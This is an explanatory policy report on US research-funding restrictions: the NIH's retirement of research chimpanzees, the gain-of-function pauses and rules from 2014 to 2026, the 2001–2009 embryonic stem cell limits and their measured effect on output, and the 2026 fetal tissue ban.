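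The new listing came after the 2011 funding pause and the 2013 retirements, so it cannot have caused them. It probably made keeping the remaining 50 animals harder to justify, since the NIH would have been paying for a colony that researchers might not get permission to use. Much earlier, the Institute of Medicine report had given Collins a scientific reason to stop most of the research, though he was free to reject it. The committee's chair, Jeffrey Kahn, writes in The Hastings Center's *Raising the Bar* that Collins's rapid implementation of the report transformed the criteria for deciding when chimpanzee research is necessary.

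Because the NIH owned chimpanzees, it could withdraw the animals as well as the money, which a grant-maker normally cannot do. Its 2013 rules covered all research on chimpanzees that it owned or supported, whoever paid for the experiment. A 2007 law barred the NIH from recalling chimpanzees for research once they had entered the federal sanctuary system, so a later director could not easily reverse the decision.

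The NIH had less control over chimpanzees that it supported but other institutions owned. In November 2015, it was paying to maintain 82 of them in San Antonio and had not decided what to do about them. It could stop the payments but could not send the animals to a sanctuary.

### Private companies and other countries

Companies had also used chimpanzees, especially to develop hepatitis treatments and antibody drugs. Data from four NIH-supported research centres show that 144 chimpanzees took part in studies from 2006 to 2010 of how safe and effective drugs were and how they behaved in the body. The Institute of Medicine committee could not tell how many of those studies private companies had funded, because the companies kept much of the information secret.

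The British drug maker GlaxoSmithKline stopped using chimpanzees in 2008. Merck, the largest company to follow, decided to stop in late 2013. "The science has advanced, and we don't really need it," its spokeswoman said in CBS News' *Merck latest pharma to end chimpanzee research*. The Humane Society of the United States had by then spent seven years asking companies to give up the research. About 25 companies eventually made the pledge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Companies pledging not to do research on chimps*, but many of them had never used chimpanzees, so their pledges ended no research. Still, the pledges suggest that few drug companies wanted to take over what the NIH was giving up.

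A company that did want to continue might still have found animals. Of the 937 chimpanzees available for American research in 2011, 325 received no support through the NIH's main chimpanzee programme. The New Iberia Research Center in Louisiana held the largest group of these. NIH retirement policy did not apply to them, but the endangered-species rule covered every captive chimpanzee in the country. Although the rule came too late to explain most of what the NIH did, it blocked much of the research that the NIH did not control.

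Researchers had few places abroad to move their chimpanzee experiments. Britain had announced in 1997 that it would not allow experiments on great apes, and the Netherlands banned them in 2003, except for hepatitis C vaccine studies already under way. The European Union adopted a ban in 2010, except for research on serious human diseases when no other method would work. No laboratory in the EU had experimented on chimpanzees since 1999. Foreign companies and academics had come to the United States, where they paid for 27 studies between 2005 and 2010.

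Scientific American reported in 2015 that Gabon was the only other country that allowed trials on captive chimpanzees for conservation purposes. The Institute of Medicine committee had been more cautious, because it could find no official policy on chimpanzee research in China or India and could not establish whether either country kept chimpanzees for research.

### Scientists' objections and slow retirements

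The Texas Biomedical Research Institute, which owned the San Antonio animals, predicted in 2013 that the cuts would delay drugs and vaccines and lead to human and chimpanzee deaths. The institute had an interest in keeping its colony in use, but its concern had some outside support, because half of the independent committee had been unwilling to rule out chimpanzees for a hepatitis C vaccine.

When the NIH gave up the last 50 chimpanzees, Frankie Trull, the president of the Foundation for Biomedical Research, asked why it would permanently remove a resource it had just decided to keep. Stephen Ross, an animal-behaviour specialist who had served on the working group, replied that retirement had always been an option if researchers did not use the animals. That means the NIH followed its own plan, but an emergency reserve can be worth having even if nobody uses it for years, and two years without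 an experiment is weak evidence about what a future epidemic might require. The working group's doubts about using chimpanzees in epidemics are a better answer to Trull.

Peter Walsh, a disease ecologist at the University of Cambridge, was trying to develop an Ebola vaccine for wild chimpanzees and needed captive ones for his trials. He worked at New Iberia with animals that the NIH neither owned nor supported, and he said the endangered-species rule had put his project in jeopardy. The rule allowed permits for research that helped wild chimpanzees, so his project might have qualified. He also blamed the NIH for narrowing the options further. He argued that many wild chimpanzees had died when hunters captured infants to stock American laboratories, and that the agency had refused the first request to help wild chimpanzees in return.

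Other scientists doubted that the move would be good for the animals. The psychobiologist Allyson Bennett pointed out that sanctuaries did not face the same strict oversight as NIH-supported laboratories, and that moving could be stressful. A University of Texas centre in Bastrop was about to lose all 139 of its government-owned chimpanzees, although it did only behavioural and observational research. Its director complained that his buildings would stand empty while the federal sanctuary, Chimp Haven in Louisiana, had to build more.

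The sanctuary had been short of money and space from the start. A law passed in 2000 capped NIH spending on retired chimpanzees at $30 million, and the agency had almost reached the limit by June 2013. Akst reports in *Chimp Retirement on Hold* that a budget delay in Congress held up the retirement of 60 animals.

In 2019, the NIH decided that some of the chimpanzees at Alamogordo were too frail to travel, saying that their age-related illnesses could lead to severe complications during a move. Animal-welfare groups sued in 2021, and a federal judge ruled the following year that the agency had broken the law by refusing to send the chimpanzees to the sanctuary, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Law requires former research chimps to be retired at a federal sanctuary* (2022) reports. The judge did not order the NIH to move them. The agency appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2024, according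 to the Humane World Action Fund (2024), which sides with the campaigners.

That November, the NIH changed its mind about the move because many of the animals' caretakers were about to retire and would be hard to replace. Chimp Haven had taken in 214 chimpanzees since the 2015 decision (Montoya Bryan, 2024, *Retired research chimps to be moved from New Mexico*), and it needed at least $4 million from private donors to house the newcomers. Twenty-one chimpanzees from Alamogordo had arrived by April 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025, *Aging former research chimps move to Chimp Haven*). One died during the transfer, probably from the anaesthetic, and the staff moved the others without it. A few NIH chimpanzees remained in Texas, some because they had bonded with a companion too frail to move.

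The NIH kept paying for the chimpanzees' care after it ended the experiments. WellBeing International reports that the agency spent $11.58 million on chimpanzee care in 2011 and still averages about $8 million a year. The NIH owned or supported 343 chimpanzees in 2024, less than half the 2011 total. It also still prepares for research proposals, and may still receive some. In July 2025, it updated its procedures for projects that would use chimpanzees or biological samples from them (NIH, 2025).

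### The 2025 policy on animal research

Collins had stressed in 2015 that his decision applied only to chimpanzees and that the NIH would continue to support research on other primates. In July 2025, the agency went much further, announcing that it would no longer invite research proposals exclusively for animal models. New calls for proposals involving animals would also have to support other approaches, such as clinical trials, computer models or organoids (small clusters of human cells that imitate some features of an organ). Some calls might exclude animals altogether.

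This changed what the NIH asked scientists to propose, but did not forbid them to use animals. The Transmitter's *NIH proposal sows concerns over future of animal research, unnecessary costs* reports that the agency had not published a final policy, and that researchers did not know how the change would work or whether the NIH would automatically reject a proposal that relied only on animals. Nicole Kleinstreuer, a senior NIH official, added to their worries by saying that the agency wanted to ensure no new animal laboratories opened to replace old ones.

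The committee on chimpanzees had found that alternatives could already replace the animals in most research. Many neuroscientists say this is not true of the mice and monkeys in their own research. Arnold Kriegstein, a neurologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who contributed to a 2023 NIH-commissioned report on alternatives, said phasing out animals now would be a "disaster" for neuroscience. A cluster of cells has no body and does not behave, so it is hard to see how it could replace a monkey in a study of how circuits across the brain control behaviour.

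Eliza Bliss-Moreau, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, expected some laboratories to add a non-animal method just to satisfy the NIH, which would weaken the main experiment. Takashi Kozai, a bioengineer at the University of Pittsburgh, thought that using the new methods more might eventually be right, but that requiring them so soon would do more harm than good. Kriegstein suggested that the NIH pay scientists directly to develop the alternatives, which he thought would produce usable replacements much faster.

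## The US funding pause on gain-of-function virus research

In October 2014, the NIH and the rest of the federal government paused funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous. These experiments are much harder to identify than the new chimpanzee projects the NIH stopped funding in 2011, because researchers often cannot know what an altered virus will do until they have made it. The government has rewritten its definition of these experiments several times since, most recently in July 2026.

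Broadly defined, gain-of-function research gives a microorganism an ability it did not have before. The new ability may be harmless. Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* gives the example of a strain that yields more vaccine, and adds that some changes make a virus less dangerous to people. The dispute is about experiments that make a pathogen deadlier, more transmissible or able to infect new species. Virologists do these experiments to learn which mutations might let an animal virus cause a pandemic, so they can watch for those mutations in nature and start developing vaccines early. Critics worry that an enhanced virus could escape from the laboratory, or that a terrorist could copy the published method.

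### The ferret experiments

H5N1 bird flu has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011, two laboratories tested whether it could spread more easily. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison built a hybrid of bird and human flu, with mutations in the bird virus's surface protein. A Dutch group under Ron Fouchier mutated the bird virus itself and then passed it from ferret to ferret. Flu researchers use ferrets because they catch and spread the disease much as people do. Both groups produced a virus that spread between ferrets through the air.

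The first argument was over publication. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that the microbiologist Michael Imperiale and more than a dozen other government advisers recommended publishing the two papers without some details. When that compromise failed, they had to choose between full publication and none. Both papers appeared in 2012. The experiments also led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

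Federal agencies kept paying for gain-of-function work until 2014, when a series of accidents at government laboratories became public. Some involved the transport of anthrax and other dangerous pathogens at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These were failures of ordinary laboratory safety, but they weakened confidence that a laboratory could contain a virus its staff had made more dangerous.

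### What the government stopped paying for

The pause began on 17 October 2014. According to the NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), it applied to work on influenza viruses and on SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease. It covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. Researchers could still study and test natural strains, unless the tests were likely to have one of these effects.

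During the pause, the NIH would give these projects no new money and would not renew their existing funding. It dealt with current grants case by case, and the government asked researchers who still had money to stop voluntarily. A laboratory partway through a budget year could therefore have continued for a while without breaking any rule. Kawaoka told NPR in *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) that he would start no new projects and would consult the NIH about experiments already under way.

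The NIH also continued to accept applications. Peer reviewers who noticed a possible gain-of-function experiment recorded it but did not lower the application's score. NIH staff then decided whether the pause applied, and could suggest different experiments to the applicant. This kept the judgement of scientific merit separate from the decision about danger.

The government could not put the same pressure on privately funded researchers. Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments* reports that the government asked everyone doing this kind of work, "federally funded or not", to pause voluntarily. There was no penalty for refusing.

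According to Discover, 21 studies lost funding. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

### Useful work inside the definition, disputed work outside it

MERS research is the clearest example of useful work that fell under the definition. The natural virus does not cause the disease in mice or other small laboratory animals, so scientists who want to test a drug or vaccine in mice must first adapt the virus to them. The pause covered this work because the adapted virus is more harmful to a mammal, even though the change may not make it more dangerous to people. Influenza vaccine researchers had a similar problem, because a mutation that helps a vaccine strain grow might also make it more harmful. The definition contained no exemption for research with a medical purpose.

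Disease surveillance was mostly exempt, but the boundary was unclear there too. A scientist who collects a flu virus from a wild bird may want to know whether it can infect mammals. Infecting one ferret with the sample tests a natural virus, but if the scientist passes the virus through many ferrets in turn, it may adapt to them, as Fouchier's did.

The definition also left out some research that alarmed critics. It did not cover Ebola, for instance, although an experiment to make Ebola spread through the air would be at least as worrying as the one on bird flu. For the three viruses it did cover, whether the pause applied to an experiment depended on what the NIH expected the experiment to produce.

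The most disputed of these judgements came in mid-2016, when an NIH committee considered a US-funded coronavirus project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes members privately debating whether the project needed stricter scrutiny, then letting it proceed on unchecked assumptions. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group and a harsh critic of the NIH, but its account is based on the agency's own emails. The dispute over such research became much more bitter after the Covid-19 pandemic began. Whatever the origin of that virus, the committee members were guessing the outcome of an experiment that their own agency was funding.

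### From a general pause to case-by-case review

Scientific American reported in 2014 that the government's advisers expected to finish their work within a year. The main group was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had also advised on the ferret papers. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard and a leading critic of the research, wanted the board to develop an objective way to assess each project's risk. He thought officials should ask whether a study would help prevent or treat disease, and whether the same money could pay for something safer. The virologist Ian Lipkin said that some gain-of-function experiments were clearly necessary and others clearly were not.

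The board commissioned a risk-benefit assessment of about 1,000 pages and a paper on ethics, and the National Academies held two symposia. *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, an article from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, dates the final recommendations to June 2016. The White House issued guidance based on them in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services published its own framework on 19 December. That day, 18 months after the final recommendations, the NIH lifted the pause, which had lasted more than three years.

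The NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) describes a new system that no longer named particular viruses. It defined a "potential pandemic pathogen" as one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. If a proposal would create, transfer or use a version of such a pathogen with increased transmissibility or virulence, the NIH had to refer it to the department before funding it. As under the pause, peer reviewers flagged such proposals without changing their scores, and NIH staff decided which ones met the definition. A department-level group of experts from several fields then reviewed those proposals and advised on whether to fund them.

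The reviewers had eight criteria. Among other things, they had to find that the science was sound, the benefits justified the risks, no safer method would answer the question equally well, and the team could work safely and respond quickly to an accident. The researchers also had to communicate their results responsibly, and the work had to be ethically justifiable.

Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward" and said its value would depend on how the reviews worked in practice. He saw a serious flaw in the rule about safer methods. If the scientific question is whether a particular flu strain can evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment will answer it, so the proposal will always pass the rule. He thought the answer would have little value, because every strain in nature is different. A stricter reviewer could avoid the flaw by first asking whether anyone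 needs to know the answer.

Tom Inglesby, who directs a centre for health security at Johns Hopkins University, objected to exempting viruses made for surveillance from review, since a dangerous new strain is just as dangerous when it is made for that purpose. He also wanted to see the framework working before the government ended the pause. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board during the ferret controversy, was more worried about publication. He thought scientists should find out what it would take for Ebola to spread through the air, but did not want the public to have the instructions.

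The department saw only what the NIH chose to refer, and NIH staff had to decide whether a pathogen was "likely" to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent before anyone had made it. A low number of referrals could therefore mean that the framework was deterring risky work or that it was failing to catch it.

### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024, the Biden administration announced a broader policy, to take effect a year later. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the policy used the term "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" because "gain of function" had become too vague. It gave more attention to plant and animal diseases, and reserved the closest scrutiny for attempts to recreate extinct pathogens. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance, but was disappointed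 that the public would learn so little about individual projects.

President Trump replaced the policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. His executive order called for an end to "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write new rules. Two days later, the NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would accept no more applications for such research.

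The order applied to work on any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease. An experiment counted as dangerous if it could have significant consequences for society and sought or achieved any of seven outcomes. These included making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or immunity, changing which species it could infect, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

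On 18 June, the NIH gave the details in a second *Implementation Update* (2025). It would terminate funding for dangerous research by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight. It would suspend all other such projects until a new policy was in force, and would not consider requests for exceptions. Researchers had until 30 June to check their own work for dangerous research the NIH had missed.

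By late July, the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. It also cites a letter in which the NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed 172 more awards for possible suspension.

Twelve of the tuberculosis projects fell under the part of the definition that covers drug resistance. Researchers often study how bacteria resist an antibiotic by growing them with the drug and examining the survivors, which are resistant. An experiment meant to overcome resistance therefore also produces it. Tuberculosis already kills more people than any other single infection, and resistant strains are already circulating, so it is hard to see these studies as a new danger comparable to airborne bird flu. Treatment Action Group says that NIH reviewers had judged nearly a dozen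 of the tuberculosis studies safe, and that Memoli overruled them.

The NIH defended his decision. It said, in a statement reposted as OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that its leaders had asked staff to list every project that might meet the definition, and that the staff had wrongly used their own judgement to shorten the list. Starting with a broad list would be sensible if a proper review followed within weeks, but the NIH had ruled out exceptions, and the new policy, due in early September 2025, came out almost eleven months late. In a letter led by the American Society for Microbiology, ASM (2025), forty organisations protested that the suspensions were making the country more vulnerable to infectious disease.

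Lipsitch cautiously supported the executive order, but other experts thought its wording was too broad, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported at the time.

### The 2026 prohibition

The U.S. Government's new rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), are dated 20 July and became public on 28 July. They forbid federal agencies to fund dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in *Announcement* (2026) that they contained the first explicit prohibition on such research. The table shows how the definition has changed since 2014.

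| Rule | Pathogens | Experiments | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Reasonably expected to increase harm or airborne spread in mammals | No new or continuing money, with exceptions |
| 2017 framework | Any likely to spread uncontrollably and cause severe disease in people | Reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced version | Department-level review before funding |
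| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin that can cause disease | Seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, with possible significant consequences for society | Suspension, or termination for some foreign projects |
| 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent, including those that affect only plants or animals | Seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, with possible significant harm to society | No federal money |

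The 2026 policy adds a second category, "potential" dangerous research, for experiments that might produce one of the seven outcomes. Experts must think the outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood", so a result that is technically possible but very unlikely does not count. An agency may fund this research only after an independent body has reviewed it and made a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The researcher must also plan changes to the experiment that will keep it from becoming dangerous.

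Researchers first classify their own proposals, and their institutions certify them. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers have declared safe. If a funded experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the researcher must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for more life-science funding for up to five years.

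Even some supporters of tighter control think the wording will confuse researchers. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch, now at Stanford, says the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". The outcome will depend largely on how the independent body interprets a "substantial risk", which leads to a ban, and a "non-trivial likelihood", which leads only to a review. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories were too broad and would hamper the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and better training instead.

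The ban does not cover work done entirely on a computer, unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern. A researcher may therefore use software to design a more dangerous virus, but needs at least the independent body's approval to make it with federal money. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) highlights a provision under which the White House will convene a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

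The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the agencies have set up the independent body, which was due by 18 October, and published their own guidance, due by 17 November. Even if they met both deadlines, some researchers will have waited 17 months just to have their projects assessed under the new rules. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an assessment of each project's possible consequences. A list is easier to apply but does not cover pathogens that its writers failed to anticipate.

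### Did the pause do more good than harm?

The case for the 2014 pause is that it gave the government time to write rules before its grantees made more enhanced viruses. According to HHS's *Deliberative Process and Funding Pause on Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research*, the goal was a new policy for funding such research. The pause disrupted fairly little research, since it affected only 21 projects. It also encouraged at least one laboratory to look for safer methods. During the pause, Kawaoka's group used a system with no live virus to study mutations that help bird flu multiply in mammalian cells. This could not fully replace the stopped experiments, and when the pause ended, Kawaoka planned to test the same mutations in viruses.

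A funding rule can also change quickly. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that oversight had to be flexible because policy seldom moves as fast as science. The NIH stopped accepting new applications two days after the 2025 order. But the same speed let the government discard the 2024 policy a day before it took effect, after universities had had a year to prepare.

The delay harmed the researchers whose work stopped. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist then at Boston University, described colleagues' experiments in limbo and a great deal of time spent justifying the work. By December 2017, some of the research was out of date, and most of the remaining projects had to apply again. These losses would be easier to justify if the pause had lasted only one year, as the advisers expected. The 2025 suspensions are even harder to defend because they affected more projects, allowed no exceptions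 and included studies that the agency's own reviewers considered safe.

Neither pause stopped research that the federal government did not fund. That may have mattered little for academic virologists, who depend heavily on public grants. Kawaoka, for example, waited for the NIH to lift the pause before proposing the experiments it had ruled out. A company with its own laboratory and no federal grants would not have had that reason to wait.

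The 2026 policy goes further, because universities that receive federal life-science money must now check all their projects for dangerous research and report each year on any that other funders support. The policy does not forbid that research. Institutions without federal money need not report anything, although the government warns that ignoring the policy may count against them if they later apply for federal funding. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. The rules on companies that sell made-to-order DNA have the same gap, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*. Federal grantees must follow a screening policy meant to keep dangerous sequences from people who might misuse them, and only Congress can extend it to everyone else.

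Withdrawing money from foreign laboratories can reduce American influence over their research. While the NIH funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, it could have demanded changes to the experiments as a condition of the grant. It loses that power once it ends a foreign project's funding.

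## Stem cell research that continued on other money

From 2001 to 2009, the federal government paid for research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cells came from lines that existed when the restriction began. Unlike Kawaoka during the gain-of-function pause, many stem cell scientists did not wait for the government to lift the restriction. American research fell behind for about three years, then largely recovered with help from private donors and foreign partners.

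### The August 2001 rule

Embryonic stem cells come from an embryo about a week old. They can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, so scientists hoped to use them to replace the brain cells that die in Parkinson's disease or the insulin-producing cells that diabetics need. Embryonic stem cells divide indefinitely in the right conditions. The cells that descend from one embryo form a stem cell line, and a laboratory can send batches of the line to other researchers. Starting a line destroys the embryo, which opponents regard as taking a human life.

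James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. A 1995 law prohibited federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, so Thomson used money from Geron, a biotechnology company. The Clinton administration then decided that the government could fund research on the cells if someone else had paid to obtain them. The NIH invited grant applications in August 2000, but it had made no grants by the time George W. Bush took office and his administration put the applications on hold (Furman, Murray and Stern, *Growing Stem Cells*, 2012).

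Bush announced his own policy on 9 August 2001. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) limits federal money to existing stem cell lines from surplus embryos, created for reproduction, that fertility patients had donated with informed consent and without payment. NIH required that the process of making the line had begun by 9 p.m. that day. The government would not fund research on newer lines, the creation of embryos for research, or human cloning.

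Bush argued that for the existing lines "the life and death decision has already been made". The deadline for a line to qualify came with the announcement, so nobody could destroy another embryo to get a grant. But the rule applied only to federal money, so companies, states and foundations could still pay scientists to make new lines, which meant destroying more embryos. Bush's stated aim was to keep taxpayer money from encouraging this, and the rule could achieve that even if the research continued.

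Neither side was happy with the compromise. Opponents of the research disliked any federal support for work that depended on destroyed embryos, while many scientists had expected much freer use of the money. Yet the policy led to the first federal grants for research on these cells.

### How many lines scientists could use

The White House expected more than 60 stem cell lines to be available. In November 2001, the NIH published a registry of 72 lines at 11 institutions, but BioCentury's *NIH posts stem cell registry* (2001) reported that some entries were cells nobody had yet turned into a working line. The registry grew to 78 entries, and a later government *Fact Sheet* reported that 16 of them had failed to become usable lines.

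Federally funded researchers could use only about 19 lines in mid-2004, according to California Healthline's *NIH Announces Plans To Open National Embryonic Stem Cell Bank*. *Stem Cell Research* (Johnson and Williams, 2005) put the number at 22 the following May, little more than a third of what the White House had expected. Most of the lines created before the deadline had also been grown on mouse cells, and the contamination made them a poor basis for treating patients.

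Basic research on the approved lines could continue, and by February 2004 suppliers had sent more than 400 shipments of them. But scientists kept making new lines with private money, and generally thought the new lines more promising than the approved ones. The restriction therefore hindered federally funded research more as the field advanced, although the rule did not change.

A scientist who wanted to use newer lines while keeping federal grants had to separate that work, physically and organisationally, from federally funded work. This could require a second laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. Fred Gage, who studied how stem cells become brain cells at the Salk Institute in California, told The Scientist for its article *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field. The work had taken up his time and drawn resources from other projects.

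Harvard could afford the separation, and several of its professors kept distinct laboratories for embryonic stem cells. A less wealthy university would have found this much harder, since it would have needed the extra rooms and equipment before doing any experiments on the newer lines.

### States, donors and foreign laboratories

The largest state response came from California, where voters approved Proposition 71 in 2004. This bond measure provided $3 billion and created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), which its *2025 Annual Report* calls the first state agency dedicated to funding stem cell research. *The academic biomedical workforce is aging and it will affect academic funding*, an opinion piece in Science 2.0, also gives the $3 billion figure. It criticises the spending and complains that Bush's opponents misrepresented his limit as a ban.

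The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, out of $550 million for all stem cell research. California's $3 billion was 125 times that $24 million, though the state planned to spend it over many years and partly on other stem cell research.

Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin also authorised money for the research or its facilities. The money arrived slowly. New Jersey was the first state to fund research projects, in December 2005, and by 2007 states had awarded only a limited part of the approved money as grants. A few states restricted the research instead. Louisiana prohibited the destruction of embryos for any purpose, a ban that also covered privately funded research. But most of the restrictive states did not have strong biology departments.

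Private donors could move faster. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 it had received about $50 million in donations. Cornell, Johns Hopkins, Stanford and several other institutions each received private pledges of more than $10 million. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after the rule, but they could not calculate the private total precisely because companies and donors had no common place to report it. Spending was also much lower than the amounts promised. In 2005, Harvard's institute had begun distributing only about $1.8 million in grants.

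American scientists could also work with colleagues abroad. Britain, China, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden allowed research on new lines, and some of these governments increased their support in the hope of overtaking the United States. In a joint project, the foreign laboratory could work on the new lines while the American partners did the work their grants allowed. However, most foreign budgets were small, and only a few laboratories had much experience with the cells. Laws also limited the choice of partners, since Austria, Ireland and Italy prohibited research on embryonic stem cells and Germany allowed it only on existing lines.

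### How far American research fell behind

Furman and colleagues tried to estimate how much research American scientists would have produced without the policy. For comparison, they needed a similar field that the policy had not affected. Paper counts before and after 2001 would have differed even without the policy, because the field was new and growing and other countries were increasing their share of science in general.

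The comparison field was RNA interference, a way of reducing the activity of chosen genes. American scientists made an important breakthrough in it in 1998, the same year as Thomson's breakthrough in stem cells. Before 2001, the two fields spread to other countries at similar rates. Scientists could not easily switch between them, and the government put no special restriction on RNA interference.

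The study starts from 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. For each year up to 2007, the researchers counted the papers that cited them, as a measure of work that built on the original discoveries. They sorted the citing papers by whether the main contact author worked in the United States.

They then used a method called difference-in-differences to compare American output with foreign output in each field, before and after the policy. Suppose American stem cell papers fell from one for every foreign paper to one for every two, while the ratio in RNA interference stayed the same. The estimated American loss would be 50%. If the ratio had halved in both fields, the estimated effect would be zero, since something other than the stem cell policy had presumably caused the change. The actual calculation also adjusted for the age of each paper, the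 calendar year and how often different papers tend to attract citations.

The researchers estimate that, overall, American output was 35–40% below what they would have expected. The shortfall was about 51% in 2001 and averaged nearly 59% in 2002 and 2003. It averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Scientists at the 25 leading American research universities returned almost to the expected level after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only partly. Papers by Americans working with foreign colleagues fell sharply in 2001 but not in later years. This pattern fits the researchers' interviews, which suggested that the rule was a bigger problem for institutions that relied heavily on federal money.

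The fall in 2001 is hard to attribute to the August rule. A project typically takes six months to a year to produce a published paper, so most papers published that year came from work begun before the rule. Furman and colleagues think that uncertainty after the presidential election discouraged scientists before Bush announced his decision. Their estimate therefore includes the effects of that uncertainty and the hold on applications as well as the rule, and cannot cleanly separate them.

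The study's estimate also depends on RNA interference research being a good guide to what would have happened otherwise. If American scientists had some unrelated advantage in that field after 2001, the study would exaggerate the damage to stem cell research. The researchers got similar results when they instead compared the stem cell papers with papers published next to them in the same journals. A comparison with other kinds of stem cell research showed a clear American loss only in 2002 and 2003. That comparison is less useful, because scientists discouraged from working on human embryos could easily have moved into those fields and changed their output too.

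Citations do not show whether the rule delayed a treatment, and the study would miss a new approach that cited none of the 16 early papers. Since the study measures American output relative to foreign output, it also cannot show how much research the world lost. Some of the American shortfall may reflect faster growth abroad.

The study is weaker evidence about which funding caused the recovery. State grants cannot have started it, because output began to rise in 2004 and the first state research grants came at the end of 2005. Private money is a better explanation for the leading universities, though the researchers did not track which grants paid for which papers. Federal support for the approved stem cell lines was also growing, and reached $88 million in the 2008 fiscal year.

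Despite these uncertainties, the evidence suggests that the main public funder slowed the research in the United States and moved more of it to rich universities and international teams. The research continued because others wanted the results enough to pay for it. The field was also small, and Furman and colleagues doubt that private donors could replace federal money as well in a much larger field.

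In March 2009, President Barack Obama reversed the rule by executive order and allowed federal funding for research on lines created after August 2001. The NIH approved the first new lines that December. But the order could not repeal the 1995 law, so scientists still needed other money to destroy embryos and start new lines. Lawsuits and political challenges soon made federal funding uncertain again.

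### The 2026 decision on fetal tissue

On 22 January 2026, the NIH stopped supporting research that uses human fetal tissue from elective abortions. Scientists use this tissue to study how organs develop before birth, and to make mice with human immune systems for testing treatments against viruses such as HIV. The decision took effect immediately and applied to the NIH's own laboratories and all the grants and contracts it awards (NIH, 2026).

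Researchers may still use tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths. According to UCSF's *NIH Fetal Tissue Change of Policy*, those with current grants can keep them by moving the money from experiments with prohibited tissue to permitted work within the same project.

HHS (2026), the NIH's parent department, announced its own ban the next day. The Department of War followed on 20 October with a memorandum that covers research it conducts or supports, as Ertelt (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research*, an article for an anti-abortion news site. The memorandum expires in October 2028.

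The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, gave scientific and moral reasons. He said public money should go to newer methods, such as organoids, computer models and tissue chips (small devices containing living cells). He also said publicly funded research should reflect Americans' values, and Ertelt quotes him as calling the use of tissue from abortions "morally abhorrent".

The NIH added that its support for fetal tissue research had declined steadily since 2019, to only 77 projects in the 2024 financial year. Scientific American's *NIH ends fetal tissue research* puts their cost at $53 million, out of an NIH budget of nearly $48 billion.

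Jerome Zack, who uses the tissue at the University of California, Los Angeles, said earlier restrictions had caused the decline in projects. The first Trump administration limited the research in 2019, and the following year a review board rejected almost every proposal it considered. The Biden administration lifted the restrictions in 2021. If Zack is right, the low number of projects is poor evidence that scientists no longer need the tissue. The NIH had similarly cited low demand as evidence that scientists no longer needed chimpanzees, after its own rules had discouraged them from applying to use the animals.

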